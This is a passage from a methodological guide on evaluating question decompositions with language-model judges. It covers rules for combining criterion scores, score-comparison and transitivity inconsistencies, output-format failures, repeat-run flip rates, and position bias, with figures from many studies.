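A researcher who wants a winner for more pairs has to assume something about how the criteria are weighted. Pan and colleagues tested such assumptions on HUMAINE, a collection in which people compared chatbots on four criteria and also named an overall winner. They applied several rules for picking a winner to people's own ratings, with no model involved, and checked the results against the same people's overall choices. Disagreement here covers only comparisons in which the person named a winner.

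| Rule | Comparisons decided | Disagreement with the person's overall choice |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Pareto | 78.0% | 0.9% |
| Every weight between 0.2 and 0.4 | 80.5% | 1.0% |
| Equal weights | 87.8% | 1.9% |

If the weights can vary between 0.2 and 0.4, a chatbot that leads on three of the four criteria always wins, but one that leads on two and trails on one, with the fourth tied, may not. With equal weights, the chatbot that leads on more criteria always wins.

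The overall error rates look low because most comparisons are easy. Of the comparisons that the 0.2 to 0.4 rule added to those the strict Pareto rule decided, 3.9% went against the person's choice. The rate was about 13% for comparisons that only equal weights could decide, so those are the ones worth sending to a human reader.

Equal weights may work less well for decompositions, because a missing fact can make a list useless even if the list is better on every other criterion.

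People who find it hard to put numbers on their preferences can choose between a few conflicting pairs instead. Each choice rules out some weights, and the researcher keeps the rest. Pan and colleagues tried this with 80 raters from another collection, MultiPref, using up to four choices per rater. This method decided 110 more of the 4,847 comparisons than the strict Pareto rule. Raters had named an overall winner in 106 of those 110, and the method's verdict differed from the rater's choice in 16. Two raters made choices that no set of weights could fit.

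### When scores and comparisons disagree

Even without conflicting criteria, a judge can score one answer higher but prefer another when comparing them directly. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had models score chatbot answers one at a time and also compare them in pairs. A score-comparison inconsistency occurs when the higher-scoring answer fails to win the comparison, or when answers with equal scores don't tie. The conflict ratio, which is the share of pairs where the two ways of judging disagree like this, was 23.32% for Llama 3.1 70B and 27.95% for GPT-4o.

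Wang and colleagues blame this mainly on coarse scores, since two answers of different quality can both get a 4 out of 5. Their solution uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible scores before it outputs one:

1. Ask the judge for a score on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100.
2. Record the probability of each possible score, not just the score that the judge outputs.
3. Adjust the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This is necessary because the model also assigns some probability to words that aren't scores.
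4. Multiply each score by its probability and add up the results to get the expected value.
5. Rescale the expected value to the original range.

In one of their examples, on the five-point scale, the judge gives a probability of 0.62 to a score of 3 and 0.38 to a score of 4. The usual method would most likely return a 3, but the expected value is 3.38. An answer with almost all of its probability on 3 would have an expected value close to 3, so using the expected value separates two answers that would otherwise often get the same score.

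Expected-value scoring reduced the conflict ratio from 23.32% to 14.89% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 27.95% to 22.60% for GPT-4o. Part of this reduction comes almost automatically from breaking ties. A pair counts as inconsistent when both answers have the same whole-number score but the comparison names a winner. Expected values are rarely equal, so they break most of these ties, and even breaking ties at random would remove about half of these inconsistencies.

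Accuracy improved much less. On the five-point scale, the expected value was closer than the ordinary score to a human-checked reference score 51.8% of the time for Llama 3.1 70B and 50.3% for GPT-4o.

Finer scores also don't settle how to weight the criteria. If A's rationality score were 3.38 instead of 3, A would win by less than a tenth of a point under equal weights, but B would still win clearly under weights of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. It makes more sense to treat A's small lead as a tie, and Wang and colleagues recommend setting a small tolerance for this purpose.

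They also tried judging factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately. The average conflict ratio across the three was 52.20% for Llama 3.1 70B, and expected-value scoring reduced it to 41.47%. This experiment used fewer questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. But they are not evidence that scores on single criteria are more dependable than overall scores.

The problem gets worse when the candidates are similar. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen models as judges of six answers to each of 650 questions. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, GPT-5 Chat's scores and comparisons agreed on 77.7% of pairs. When all six came from the same model, they agreed on only 41.5%, though GPT-5 Chat had the highest agreement of the thirteen in both cases. Lists from successive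 versions of one model are more like the same-model answers.

Both studies collected scores and comparisons in separate runs, so the judge did not have its earlier scores available when it chose a winner. A RISE-style prompt asks for both in one output, which probably makes disagreements less common but also means that a single output can contradict itself. A researcher can look for such contradictions in the saved outputs without any further calls to the judge:

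| Scores | Verdict they support |
|---|---|
| One list is ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none | That list |
| The lists are level on every criterion | Tie |
| Each list is ahead on at least one criterion | None, unless the rubric states a trade-off |

He and colleagues report only win rates for this comparison, so readers can't tell how often GPT-4o's verdicts departed from its scores. A verdict that departs from the scores isn't always wrong. In the film example, a lenient judge could give candidates X and Y identical scores and still correctly prefer X, whose questions cover both release years. That would suggest the rubric is missing a criterion.

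### When comparisons disagree with each other

Verdicts on different pairs can also be inconsistent with each other. Wang and colleagues call this intransitivity and describe two forms. In circular inconsistency, A beats B and B beats C, but A doesn't beat C. In inequality inconsistency, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C don't tie. At least one of these occurred in 15.22% of groups of five answers for Llama 3.1 70B and in 24.33% for GPT-4o.

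Most cases involved ties. The usual method creates many of them because it judges each pair in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts differ. Wang and colleagues instead add up the probability of each outcome across the two orders and choose the largest total. Suppose the judge gives A 0.50, B 0.30 and a tie 0.20 in one order, and A 0.35, B 0.45 and a tie 0.20 in the other. The usual method records a tie, but the totals are 0.85 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.40 for a tie, so A wins. Adding the probabilities lowered the rate of intransitive groups to 4.40% for Llama 3.1 70B and 6.01% for GPT-4o.

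Some of the original ties may have been reasonable, though. Two differences that are each too small to matter can add up to one that does, so a judge could tie A with B and B with C and still be right to prefer A to C.

Feng and colleagues suggest that inconsistency also arises because the judge applies different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question, which they call situational preference. To test this, they had the judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair. The number of verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%, so most of the inconsistency remained.

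Pairwise comparisons can produce a circle, in which list A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even when a program computes every winner from weighted scores. This can happen because the model scores a list again each time it compares it with a different one. If each list had one fixed set of scores, the weighted totals could not produce a circle.

### How closely verdicts follow the criteria

When a judge is free to choose the winner, its criterion scores may have little to do with the choice. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, introduced a measure called schematic adherence, which is the share of the variation in a judge's overall verdicts that its criterion scores can explain. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) sets out the calculation. It starts by fitting a formula to the judge's outputs,

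o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + βₖfₖ + ε,

where o is the overall verdict, f₁ to fₖ are the scores on the k criteria, the βs are the weights that fit best, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. A second formula adds squares and products of the scores, in case, for example, the judge is especially harsh on an answer that fails two criteria at once. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two R² values, where R² is 1 if the formula explains all the variation and 0 if it explains none.

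The results ranged from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o mini. Even the best-fitting formula therefore left about a quarter of the variation in GPT-4o mini's verdicts unexplained by its criterion scores, and 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The rest could come from unstated criteria, weights that change between questions or chance, and the regression can't tell these apart. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites earlier work by Feuer and others as evidence that judges give criteria different implicit importance, so a free verdict may still depend on weights that nobody chose.

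Feuer and colleagues also found correlations above 0.93 between criteria. A judge whose scores are this closely correlated may be forming one general impression and repeating it under each criterion. If the errors in four criteria were correlated at 0.93, the four would be equivalent to only about 1.06 independent criteria, according to the formula from Shen and colleagues. But a high correlation between scores doesn't prove that the errors are correlated, because a good answer may be better on every criterion.

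When the four criterion scores are highly correlated, most weightings give the same winner, because a list that is ahead on one criterion will usually be ahead on the others. The researcher can check this by counting the pairs in which criteria favor different lists. If there are very few, the weights hardly matter, but the four scores probably contain little more information than one.

### Choosing a combination rule

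Computing the verdict in code makes the rule public and guarantees that the same scores lead to the same result. Pan and colleagues recommend this even for judges that reason well, since it changes nothing when the judge has followed the rule. However, the code can't correct a wrong score or detect a fault that the rubric doesn't cover.

A judge that decides freely can notice such a fault, but readers can't tell whether its choice reflects a real fault or a preference for whichever list came first.

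The researcher can also report a win rate for each criterion instead of naming an overall winner. For RISE, this would show whether newer versions miss fewer needed facts or only write fewer unnecessary sub-questions.

One call to the judge can supply the material for all three. For the revised rubric in the previous section, the code could apply these steps in order:

1. A list that scores 1 for simplicity loses to a list that scores 2 or 3.
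2. If that doesn't decide the pair, the list with the higher sufficiency score wins.
3. If sufficiency is equal, the list with the higher total for economy, order and simplicity wins.
4. If those totals are equal, the result is a tie.

This ranks the four film candidates in the order X, Z, Y, W. Z's extra question now counts against it less than Y's wrong question does against Y. Without the step about simplicity, W would beat Y because W scores 3 for sufficiency. The strict Pareto rule would put X ahead of the other three but leave those three unranked. Pan and colleagues point out that strict priorities and vetoes like these need separate rules, because a weighted total lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another.

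No study has tested this rule, and other researchers might reasonably order the steps differently. They should choose the order before they see any results, since trying several rules makes it easy to find one that favours the newer version. The judge can still give its own verdict after the scores. Pairs where its verdict differs from the code's result are worth reading by hand, because they may reveal a wrong score or a criterion missing from the rubric.

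## Fixing the output format and repeating runs

A program can apply a combination rule only if it can read the judge's scores. Researchers therefore ask the judge to answer in a fixed structure, usually JSON text with each value in a named field. Any departure from that structure is called format drift.

If the judge's output drifts from the required syntax, a program can't read it. The judge may write a sentence before the JSON, rename a field or reach its length limit before the closing bracket. Drift in meaning is harder to notice because the program reads the output without an error. A field may be empty, an explanation may contradict the score beside it, or the judge may have copied the template instead of filling it in.

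### Weak points in the RISE template

In the template that He and colleagues gave GPT-4o, each criterion has two scores and then an explanation, and the overall result comes last.

A language model writes its output from left to right, so a score can't be based on an explanation that comes after it. GPT-4o has to give both conciseness scores before it writes anything about conciseness, and the explanation then justifies those scores.

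The explanation fields initially contain the guiding questions, which GPT-4o is supposed to replace. If it fills in the scores but leaves the questions in place, the output is valid JSON but has no explanation.

The result field is riskier because it holds all three options in one string, "Decomposition Results 1 Decomposition Results 2 Tie", and GPT-4o has to keep only one. If GPT-4o copies the whole string, a careless parser (the code that extracts the verdict) might find "Decomposition Results 1" and record a win for the first list. If the newer version always came first, each of these errors would raise its win rate.

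The prompt also contains two conflicting instructions. It calls for a detailed explanation of which list is more effective, but it forbids any text outside the template, which has no field for an overall explanation. A judge that follows the first instruction may well add text around the JSON.

GPT-4o may have filled in the template correctly nearly every time, but the published win rates can't confirm that.

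### How often outputs fail

In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), two language models compared chatbot answers to 80 prompts and gave a verdict of A, B or tie in ordinary text. About 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's outputs had no verdict that the parser could find, compared with almost none of Claude Haiku 4.5's. In the failed outputs, Gemini had apparently repeated itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), before giving its verdict. Ayyagari suspects that setting Gemini's reasoning budget to the minimum caused the repetition, so 24% is probably not typical of the model.

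Other failures leave the syntax intact. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight judges to assess computer-written code comments in five languages. One judge, Qwen3-VL 235B, returned readable JSON almost every time in most settings. But when the prompt asked for reasoning first, the fields were empty in more than 60% of its Polish outputs and more than 80% of its Dutch ones. Counting only parsing errors would have missed these failures.

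Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, found a wider mix of problems in 37 older models. Most could include valid JSON in their output, but only a few consistently returned only JSON. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes left out closing brackets or put spaces inside field names. Several models, including GPT-4o mini, gave the verdict "somewhat_similar" when the prompt allowed only "similar" and "not_similar".

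They also read a sample of explanations from three judges. They rated up to 98% of GPT-4o's explanations as high quality, but only 80% to 86% of those from the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B, which often didn't match its verdict or were too general. On the film question, for example, a judge might explain that candidate Y asks about the wrong year but still give it a top score for sufficiency. A program can't find this kind of contradiction by comparing numbers, as it can when a verdict contradicts the scores.

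Models also copy templates in practice, at least when they are taking a test. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight tests of cybersecurity knowledge. One test told models to answer in the form "ANSWER: X", and Gemma 4 copied the placeholder on 404 of 500 questions. On part of another test, Primus-Merged gave an explanation or repeated the answer options on 950 of 1,072 questions. The parser took the first option letter it found, which in a repeated list is always A. The result field in the RISE template could fail in the same way.

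A parser can also misread a valid verdict. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade a small model's answers to quiz questions. Their parser first checked whether the verdict contained the word CORRECT. INCORRECT contains it too, so the parser counted every wrong answer as right. The first run gave 190 correct answers, 10 retracted ones and no incorrect ones. Aamir and Bin Adil had seen wrong answers in the transcripts, so they knew the count of zero was wrong. They changed the parser to match whole words and regraded the saved transcripts.

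Syntax errors can still be very rare. Berriche and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a judge in 486,620 calls, and it returned valid JSON 100.0% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 99.99% of the time on open-ended ones. Their task was simpler than comparing decompositions, since the judge only checked an answer against a key and filled in three short fields, whereas a RISE-style output has eight scores, four explanations and a verdict.

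Valid JSON can still contain a wrong verdict. When two people checked 120 deliberately difficult cases from the same audit, they found seven errors by the judge. Two of these came from a format hint that didn't suit true-or-false questions.

### A corrected schema

A schema formally specifies the fields an output must have and the values each may take. Many services can enforce a schema while the model writes by blocking any token that would break the structure. Ayyagari did this after seeing the 24% failure rate, and at least 99.8% of verdicts in the main study were then valid for every judge and every set of prompts. It isn't clear exactly why this worked so well, because a judge could also get stuck repeating itself inside a JSON field.

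With the revised rubric, the output for candidates X and Y could look like this:

```
{
  "sufficiency": {
    "reasoning": "The first list asks for both release years. The second asks for one production year instead.",
    "first": 3,
    "second": 2
  },
  "economy": {
    "reasoning": "Neither list asks for anything unrelated.",
    "first": 3,
    "second": 3
  },
  "order": {
    "reasoning": "No sub-question depends on another.",
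    "first": 3,
    "second": 3
  },
  "simplicity": {
    "reasoning": "One source can answer each sub-question.",
    "first": 3,
    "second": 3
  },
  "verdict_reasoning": "Only the first list asks for both facts that the answer depends on.",
  "verdict": "first"
}
```

In the output, the reasoning comes before the scores it supports. The schema requires every field and allows no others. It restricts each score to 1, 2 or 3 and the verdict to "first", "second" or "tie". No verdict is a substring of another, but the parser should still compare the whole value. The guiding questions belong in the instructions, where the judge can't mistake them for an answer. If the researcher shuffles the criteria between calls, the schema fields need to follow the same order.

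A schema can't guarantee that the reasoning makes sense. The code should reject a reasoning field that is blank or repeats a sentence from the prompt. Someone has to read a sample of the outputs to find explanations that contradict their scores, and 50 outputs would be enough to reveal a common problem.

### Whether the format changes the judgement

There is modest evidence that judges do better when they give their reasoning before their verdict. Biskupski and Kleber tested two versions of a basic prompt, one with the explanation first and one with the verdict first. The verdict-first version did slightly worse on average, mostly with smaller models. In the study by Katzy and colleagues, the reasoning-first prompt agreed best with human raters, but the differences between prompts were generally smaller than the variation in the results. That prompt also included seven steps for the judge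 to follow, so its small advantage may not come from the order of the fields.

More elaborate reasoning instructions can make weaker judges perform worse. In Biskupski and Kleber's tests, GPT-4o did best with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, but most of the smaller models did better with simpler prompts. On one dataset with long inputs, the step-by-step prompt also reduced the share of correctly formatted outputs to 74–85% for models of up to 32 billion parameters.

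These effects are much smaller than the one Pan and colleagues found when they switched reasoning on in a test with an explicit rule. The order of the fields probably matters less for a model that reasons before it starts the JSON, because it can work through the comparison first.

There is less evidence on enforced schemas. Ayyagari cites *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam and colleagues, 2024) as a warning that format restrictions can change how models behave on reasoning tasks. In Ayyagari's experiments, verdicts varied between runs both with and without a schema, but this doesn't show which verdicts were more accurate. A researcher can test the effect by having the model judge about 100 pairs with and without a schema, then reading the pairs where the verdict changes. Some verdicts would change even in the same format, so the comparison also needs repeated runs in each format.

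### What to do with failed outputs

Dropping failed outputs is easiest, but it can bias the win rate. Long lists give the judge more to explain, so its output is more likely to hit the length limit. If the older version writes longer lists and tends to win on the hardest questions, dropping failures removes many of its wins.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs and 24 of its outputs fail. The newer version wins 42 of the remaining 76, with no ties, for a win rate of 55%. If the older version would have won all 24 missing comparisons, the newer version's win rate over all 100 pairs is 42%. If the newer version would have won them all, it is 66%. The results don't show which version is better. With only one failure in 100 pairs, these two rates would differ by one percentage point.

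Berriche and colleagues found an extreme case on one cybersecurity task. The parser could read only two of Gemma 4's 1,000 answers, and both were correct. The test's own scoring method ignored the other 998 and gave the model a score of 100%, while counting them as wrong gave it 0.2%.

That correction makes sense for a model taking a test, but a judge's failure isn't the fault of either candidate. An empty or unreadable candidate list should lose the comparison, but neither list should lose because the judge's output is unreadable.

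Running the same call again may not help. In Ayyagari's experiment, most pairs had at least nine readable verdicts out of ten from Gemini, so the failures were concentrated in the remaining pairs. One pair failed all ten times. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Save the complete output before parsing it, along with the prompt, the model version, the settings, the time and any error message.
2. Check the output against the schema. The code may remove text around the JSON or add a missing bracket, but it should never guess a score or a verdict.
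3. If the output still fails, repeat the call up to twice. Raise the length limit if the output was cut off, and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.
4. If all three calls fail, record the pair as failed. Report the number of failures and the lowest and highest win rates they allow.
5. Stop and fix the prompt or the settings if more than 1% of outputs fail. Ayyagari used this limit for the first run and 0.5% for later ones.
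6. Count how often each verdict and score occurs, and look for impossible results such as a judge that never chooses the second list.

The researcher should repeat a call only when its output breaks the required format. If they also repeat calls whose verdicts look wrong, the results will drift towards what they expect. Asking the judge to review its own output is also a poor fix. Biskupski and Kleber tried this with six models, and it made the verdicts less accurate for nearly every combination of model and prompt.

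Error messages need their own field in the log because a parser can mistake them for answers. One test in the cybersecurity audit limited answers to five tokens, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16. All 2,189 requests failed, and the test's code saved the error messages as answers. The parser found option letters in the messages, and a few happened to be correct, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

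### Why the same prompt can give different verdicts

A model running on a cloud service often gives different verdicts on the same prompt, even at temperature 0, where it should give the same verdict every time because it always picks the most probable token.

Ayyagari lists three likely causes from earlier work but doesn't test them:

- Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many requests the service is handling together.
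- Some models pass each token through only a few parts of the network, and other users' requests can affect which parts those are.
- The service may send the same request to different hardware.

These tiny differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher. The explanation then continues from a different word and may end in a different verdict.

Ayyagari measured the effect by having four judges repeat the same comparisons ten times at temperature 0, with the model version and answers unchanged. Each comparison paired an answer from one of ten chatbots with a fixed answer from an older GPT-4 model. The prompts came from two standard collections, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. The flip rate is the chance that two runs give different verdicts on the same pair, averaged over all pairs. A change from a win to a tie counts as a flip.

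| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

An average of 5% hides a sharp divide between pairs. Gemini, the main judge, gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard pairs. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time. Ten runs can be paired in 45 ways, so if a pair's verdicts split a to 10 − a, the flip rate for that pair is

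a(10 − a) / 45.

One differing verdict out of ten gives 20%, and an even split gives 56%, so an average near 40% means that the verdicts on many of these pairs were close to evenly split. Only 26% of the pairs had a single differing verdict, and half split 3 to 7 or more evenly. The other judges' averages on Arena-Hard were similar, between 34% and 40%, so the judges differed mainly in how many pairs they gave mixed verdicts on.

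Haiku's very low flip rate may not hold for decompositions as similar as X and Y. In the earlier experiment with 80 prompts, its flip rate was about 2.9% when it compared answers from two closely related models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. That experiment also used free text and fewer prompts, so the similarity of the answers may not be the only reason for the higher rate.

Ayyagari didn't test GPT-4o, but Biskupski and Kleber ran it and 11 other judges five times at temperature 0. Agreement between runs was at least 95.54% for every combination of model and prompt. Most of their tasks asked for a yes-or-no verdict on a single answer, so verdicts could change between runs more often when a judge has to choose between two similar lists.

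### How many repeats to run

Over many pairs, most of these flips cancel out. With Gemini as the judge, no chatbot switched between beating and losing to the GPT-4 baseline overall in any of the ten runs. But two chatbots with win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% on AlpacaEval 2 changed places in four of the ten. A similarly small gap between successive versions could also reverse from run to run.

Repeating the runs reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the judge. The choice of questions adds more, because a different sample of questions would give a different win rate. Suppose two versions are equally good and there are no ties. If the judge compares n pairs R times each and has a flip rate of f, the standard error of the win rate (its typical distance from the true value) is

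√((0.25 − f/2 + f/(2R)) / n).

Here 0.25 is the variance of a single verdict, and f/2 is the part due to variation between runs. Averaging over R runs divides only that part by R.

| Plan | Calls | Standard error, 5% flip rate | Standard error, 20% flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 pairs, once each | 300 | 2.9 points | 2.9 points |
| 300 pairs, five times each | 1,500 | 2.8 points | 2.4 points |
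| 1,500 pairs, once each | 1,500 | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |

If more questions are available, judging new pairs is a better use of extra calls than repeating old ones. Ayyagari's results suggest the same. In each ranking of ten chatbots, between two and seven of the nine neighbouring pairs were too close to separate, almost entirely because the number of prompts was limited.

Ayyagari nevertheless recommends at least five runs for any published result, because a single run can't show how stable the judge is. Five runs are still too few to say much about one pair. If a list loses all five, its true chance of winning could be as high as about 45%.

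A good compromise is to judge about 100 pairs five times with an identical prompt, report the flip rate, and use the remaining calls for new questions. Repeating every pair makes sense if questions are scarce or the flip rate is high. The five calls with shuffled criteria suggested earlier can serve as repeats for calculating the win rate, but not for measuring the flip rate, because the order of the criteria can also change the verdict.

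Each pair should count once in the win rate, however many times the judge has seen it. If the newer version wins three of five runs, the pair adds 0.6 to that version's total. Treating 300 pairs judged five times as 1,500 separate pairs would give a standard error of 1.3 points instead of the correct 2.8.

Researchers should also turn off caching, which returns a stored answer to a repeated prompt and so makes a judge look more stable than it is. Ayyagari left it on, so the true flip rates may be higher than those in the table. Caching could also explain part of the gap between Haiku and the other judges.

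## Cancelling the effect of presentation order

A judge that compares two decompositions may prefer one because of its place in the prompt, a tendency called position bias. If the newer version's decomposition always comes first and the judge favours whichever comes first, the newer version will win some comparisons because of its position rather than its quality. Judging more pairs or repeating each call doesn't fix this if the order stays the same, because the bias favours the same version every time.

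### The swap test

The usual check is to judge each pair twice, once in each order. For the film question, the steps are:

1. Give the judge candidate X as the first list and candidate Y as the second, and save the verdict.
2. Make a separate call with Y first and X second. Leave everything else unchanged, including the order of the criteria.
3. Translate each verdict from a position into a candidate. "First" means X in the first call and Y in the second.
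4. Compare the two results. If the judge picked the same candidate both times, the pair is consistent.

Code that skips step 3 makes a perfectly consistent judge look as if it contradicts itself on every pair.

Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs of lists from a newer and an older version in both orders, and never declares a tie:

| Result over the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The newer version wins both times | 84 |
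| The older version wins both times | 56 |
| The first list wins both times | 48 |
| The second list wins both times | 12 |

Three measures describe this result. Consistency is the share of pairs that are consistent, here 140 out of 200, or 70%. The first-position share is the share of inconsistent pairs in which the judge chose whichever list came first, here 48 out of 60, or 80%. It would be near 50% for a judge with no preference for either position. The win rate counts each inconsistent pair as a tie, worth half a win. With 84 wins and 60 ties, the newer version's win rate is (84 + 30) / 200 = 57%.

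If the judge saw each pair in only one order, the result would depend on which version came first. If the newer version always came first, it would win its 84 pairs plus the 48 that go to the first list, for a win rate of 66%, which would look like a clear improvement. If it always came second, it would win the 84 plus the 12 that go to the second list, for a win rate of 48%, which would look like a slight decline. The swap test's win rate of 57% is the average of the two.

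That 57% is still an estimate from a limited number of questions. If w is the win rate, d the share of inconsistent pairs and n the number of pairs, the standard error is

√((w(1 − w) − d/4) / n).

The standard error here is √((0.57 × 0.43 − 0.30/4) / 200), or 2.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of 57%, from about 51% to 63%. The newer version is probably better, but the advantage could be tiny.

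With a flip rate of 5% between identical runs, chance alone would produce about 10 inconsistent pairs out of 200, and they would tend to split evenly between the two positions. Chance can't plausibly explain 60 inconsistent pairs that split 48 to 12.

### Early measurements

Peiyi Wang and others documented the problem in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023). Zheng and colleagues measured it the same year by having GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice with the same settings, then asking three judges to compare the two answers in both orders.

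| Judge | Consistent | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

These judges are obsolete, but the design is still useful because both answers came from the same model, and successive versions of one model also produce similar outputs. With GPT-4 as the judge, changing which answer came first could have moved a win rate by as much as 25 points, even though neither set of answers was systematically better.

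### Why similar candidates are more affected

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. The judges compared answers from about 40 sources with those of a fixed opponent, the older chatbot Vicuna 13B on MT-Bench and a human on DevBench. GPT-4o, the judge in the RISE study, was consistent on 76% of MT-Bench pairs and 80% of DevBench pairs, and slightly favoured the first answer on both.

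The researchers found that the length of the answers had little effect on how consistent the judges were, but the difference in the answers' quality had a large effect. Judges were most consistent when one system was much better than the other and least consistent when the two were about equal.

Part of this relationship follows from how Shi and colleagues measure quality. They define the quality gap as the distance between a system's win rate and 50%, using the judge's own verdicts and counting inconsistent pairs as ties. A system can only reach a win rate of 90% if at least 80% of its pairs are consistent, because every inconsistent pair pulls the rate towards 50%. A large gap therefore guarantees high consistency. Evenly matched systems could also have high consistency, if each won half the pairs regardless of order, so the drop in consistency between them is a real finding. A later study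 with human ratings, described below, confirms it.

### How much bias remains in newer judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges released up to April 2026. It measured position bias as how far the first-shown answer's share of wins is from 0.5 when the judge sees every pair in both orders. In the example with 200 pairs, the bias is 0.09. When there are no ties, a fixed order raises or lowers the win rate by the same amount, in this case from 57% to 66% or 48%.

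On MT-Bench the bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. GPT-4o had a bias of 0.045 and the much newer GPT-5.4 had 0.083, so a newer model isn't always less biased. The researchers switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4, which may have affected those models' scores.

They also measured how often swapping the order changed the verdict for 16 of the judges. The median rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, whose problems are harder. For GPT-4o mini, the rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on the harder problems, which suggests that a strong judge can sometimes tell difficult pairs apart reliably.

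A judge can be consistent and still be biased. For example, a judge that always chose the first list would make the same choice in every identical run. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study, scoring 0.992 out of 1 for agreement between identical runs, and also the most biased.

The bias can also be larger when judges use a rubric. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot responses containing advertisements on six criteria. On average, 31.4% of their decisions did not change as they should when the responses switched order, and the best judge's rate was 24.4%.

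Soumik (2026), whose paper is also called *Judging the Judges*, is more optimistic and concludes that position bias is now negligible. The evidence is a test in which five judges compared two identical answers. The shares of pairs in which they preferred the first and the second answer differed by at most 4 percentage points.

Identical answers are too easy a test, however, because a judge can detect the match and declare a tie. Even the old judges that Zheng and colleagues tested always did this, but they were badly biased on answers that were only similar. Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of five judges that passed Soumik's test, yet it had a bias of 0.125 in the study by Norman and colleagues, where the answers differed.

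A judge whose average lean is near zero can still be inconsistent on many pairs. If it picks the candidate shown first in some of those pairs and the one shown second in equally many others, the two cancel out in the average. Claude Sonnet 4 had a bias of only 0.008 in the same study, but when *WARP* (2026) used it as a judge and turned every inconsistent pair into a tie, 46% of its comparisons ended as ties. Researchers should therefore report consistency as well as the first-position share.

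### The direction of the bias can change

The same judge can favor the first option presented on some material and the second on other material, so measuring its order bias once and subtracting it from later results doesn't work.

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small judges compare pairs of texts from two collections in both orders. For CLEAR, a set of school reading passages, the judges chose the text that students would find easier to understand. For ASAP 2.0, a set of student essays, they chose the better essay. The table gives the first-position share.

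| Judge | CLEAR | ASAP 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 61% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 97% | 3% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 89% | 2% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 89% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 86% |

Four of the six judges reversed direction, and three of them went from one extreme to the other. The texts, the question and the prompt length all differed between the two collections, so it isn't clear which caused the reversal.

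Results for GPT-4o mini also conflict, although one is hard to interpret. In *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), the model compared pairs of summaries in both orders. It chose the same position both times for 300 pairs, and for 273 of these it chose the second. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports that the model tended to favour the first answer. GPT-4o mini compared two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times, and response A won most of the comparisons on 21 questions. The paper describes A as the response shown first, but also states that the order was random in each trial. If A was the same response in every trial, GPT-4o mini may have preferred that response rather than the first position.

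A judge model's good results on one dataset may not carry over to another. In Ayyagari's experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never changed its verdict between identical runs, and its position bias on MT-Bench was a modest 0.041. But on the summaries that Zhang and colleagues used, it chose the same position in both orders for 795 pairs, and in 794 of them it chose the second.

To learn how presentation order affects a judge's comparisons of decompositions, a researcher has to run the swap test on decompositions, using the final prompt. Changing the rubric or the output format is a good reason to run the test again.

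### Changing the prompt

The simplest remedy would be to tell the judge to ignore the order. A general request for fairness clearly isn't enough. Shi and colleagues told each model to act as an impartial judge, and none was consistent on more than 82% of the MT-Bench pairs. They didn't test the prompt without that request, so it may have helped a little. For the related problem of the order of score levels, Xu and colleagues found that an explicit instruction made almost no difference.

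Zheng and colleagues tried two other changes on their pairs of similar answers. Renaming the two assistants in the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency only from 65.0% to 66.2%. Adding three examples of good judgements raised it to 77.5% but made each call four times as expensive. They warn that a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate, and that the examples could introduce new biases.

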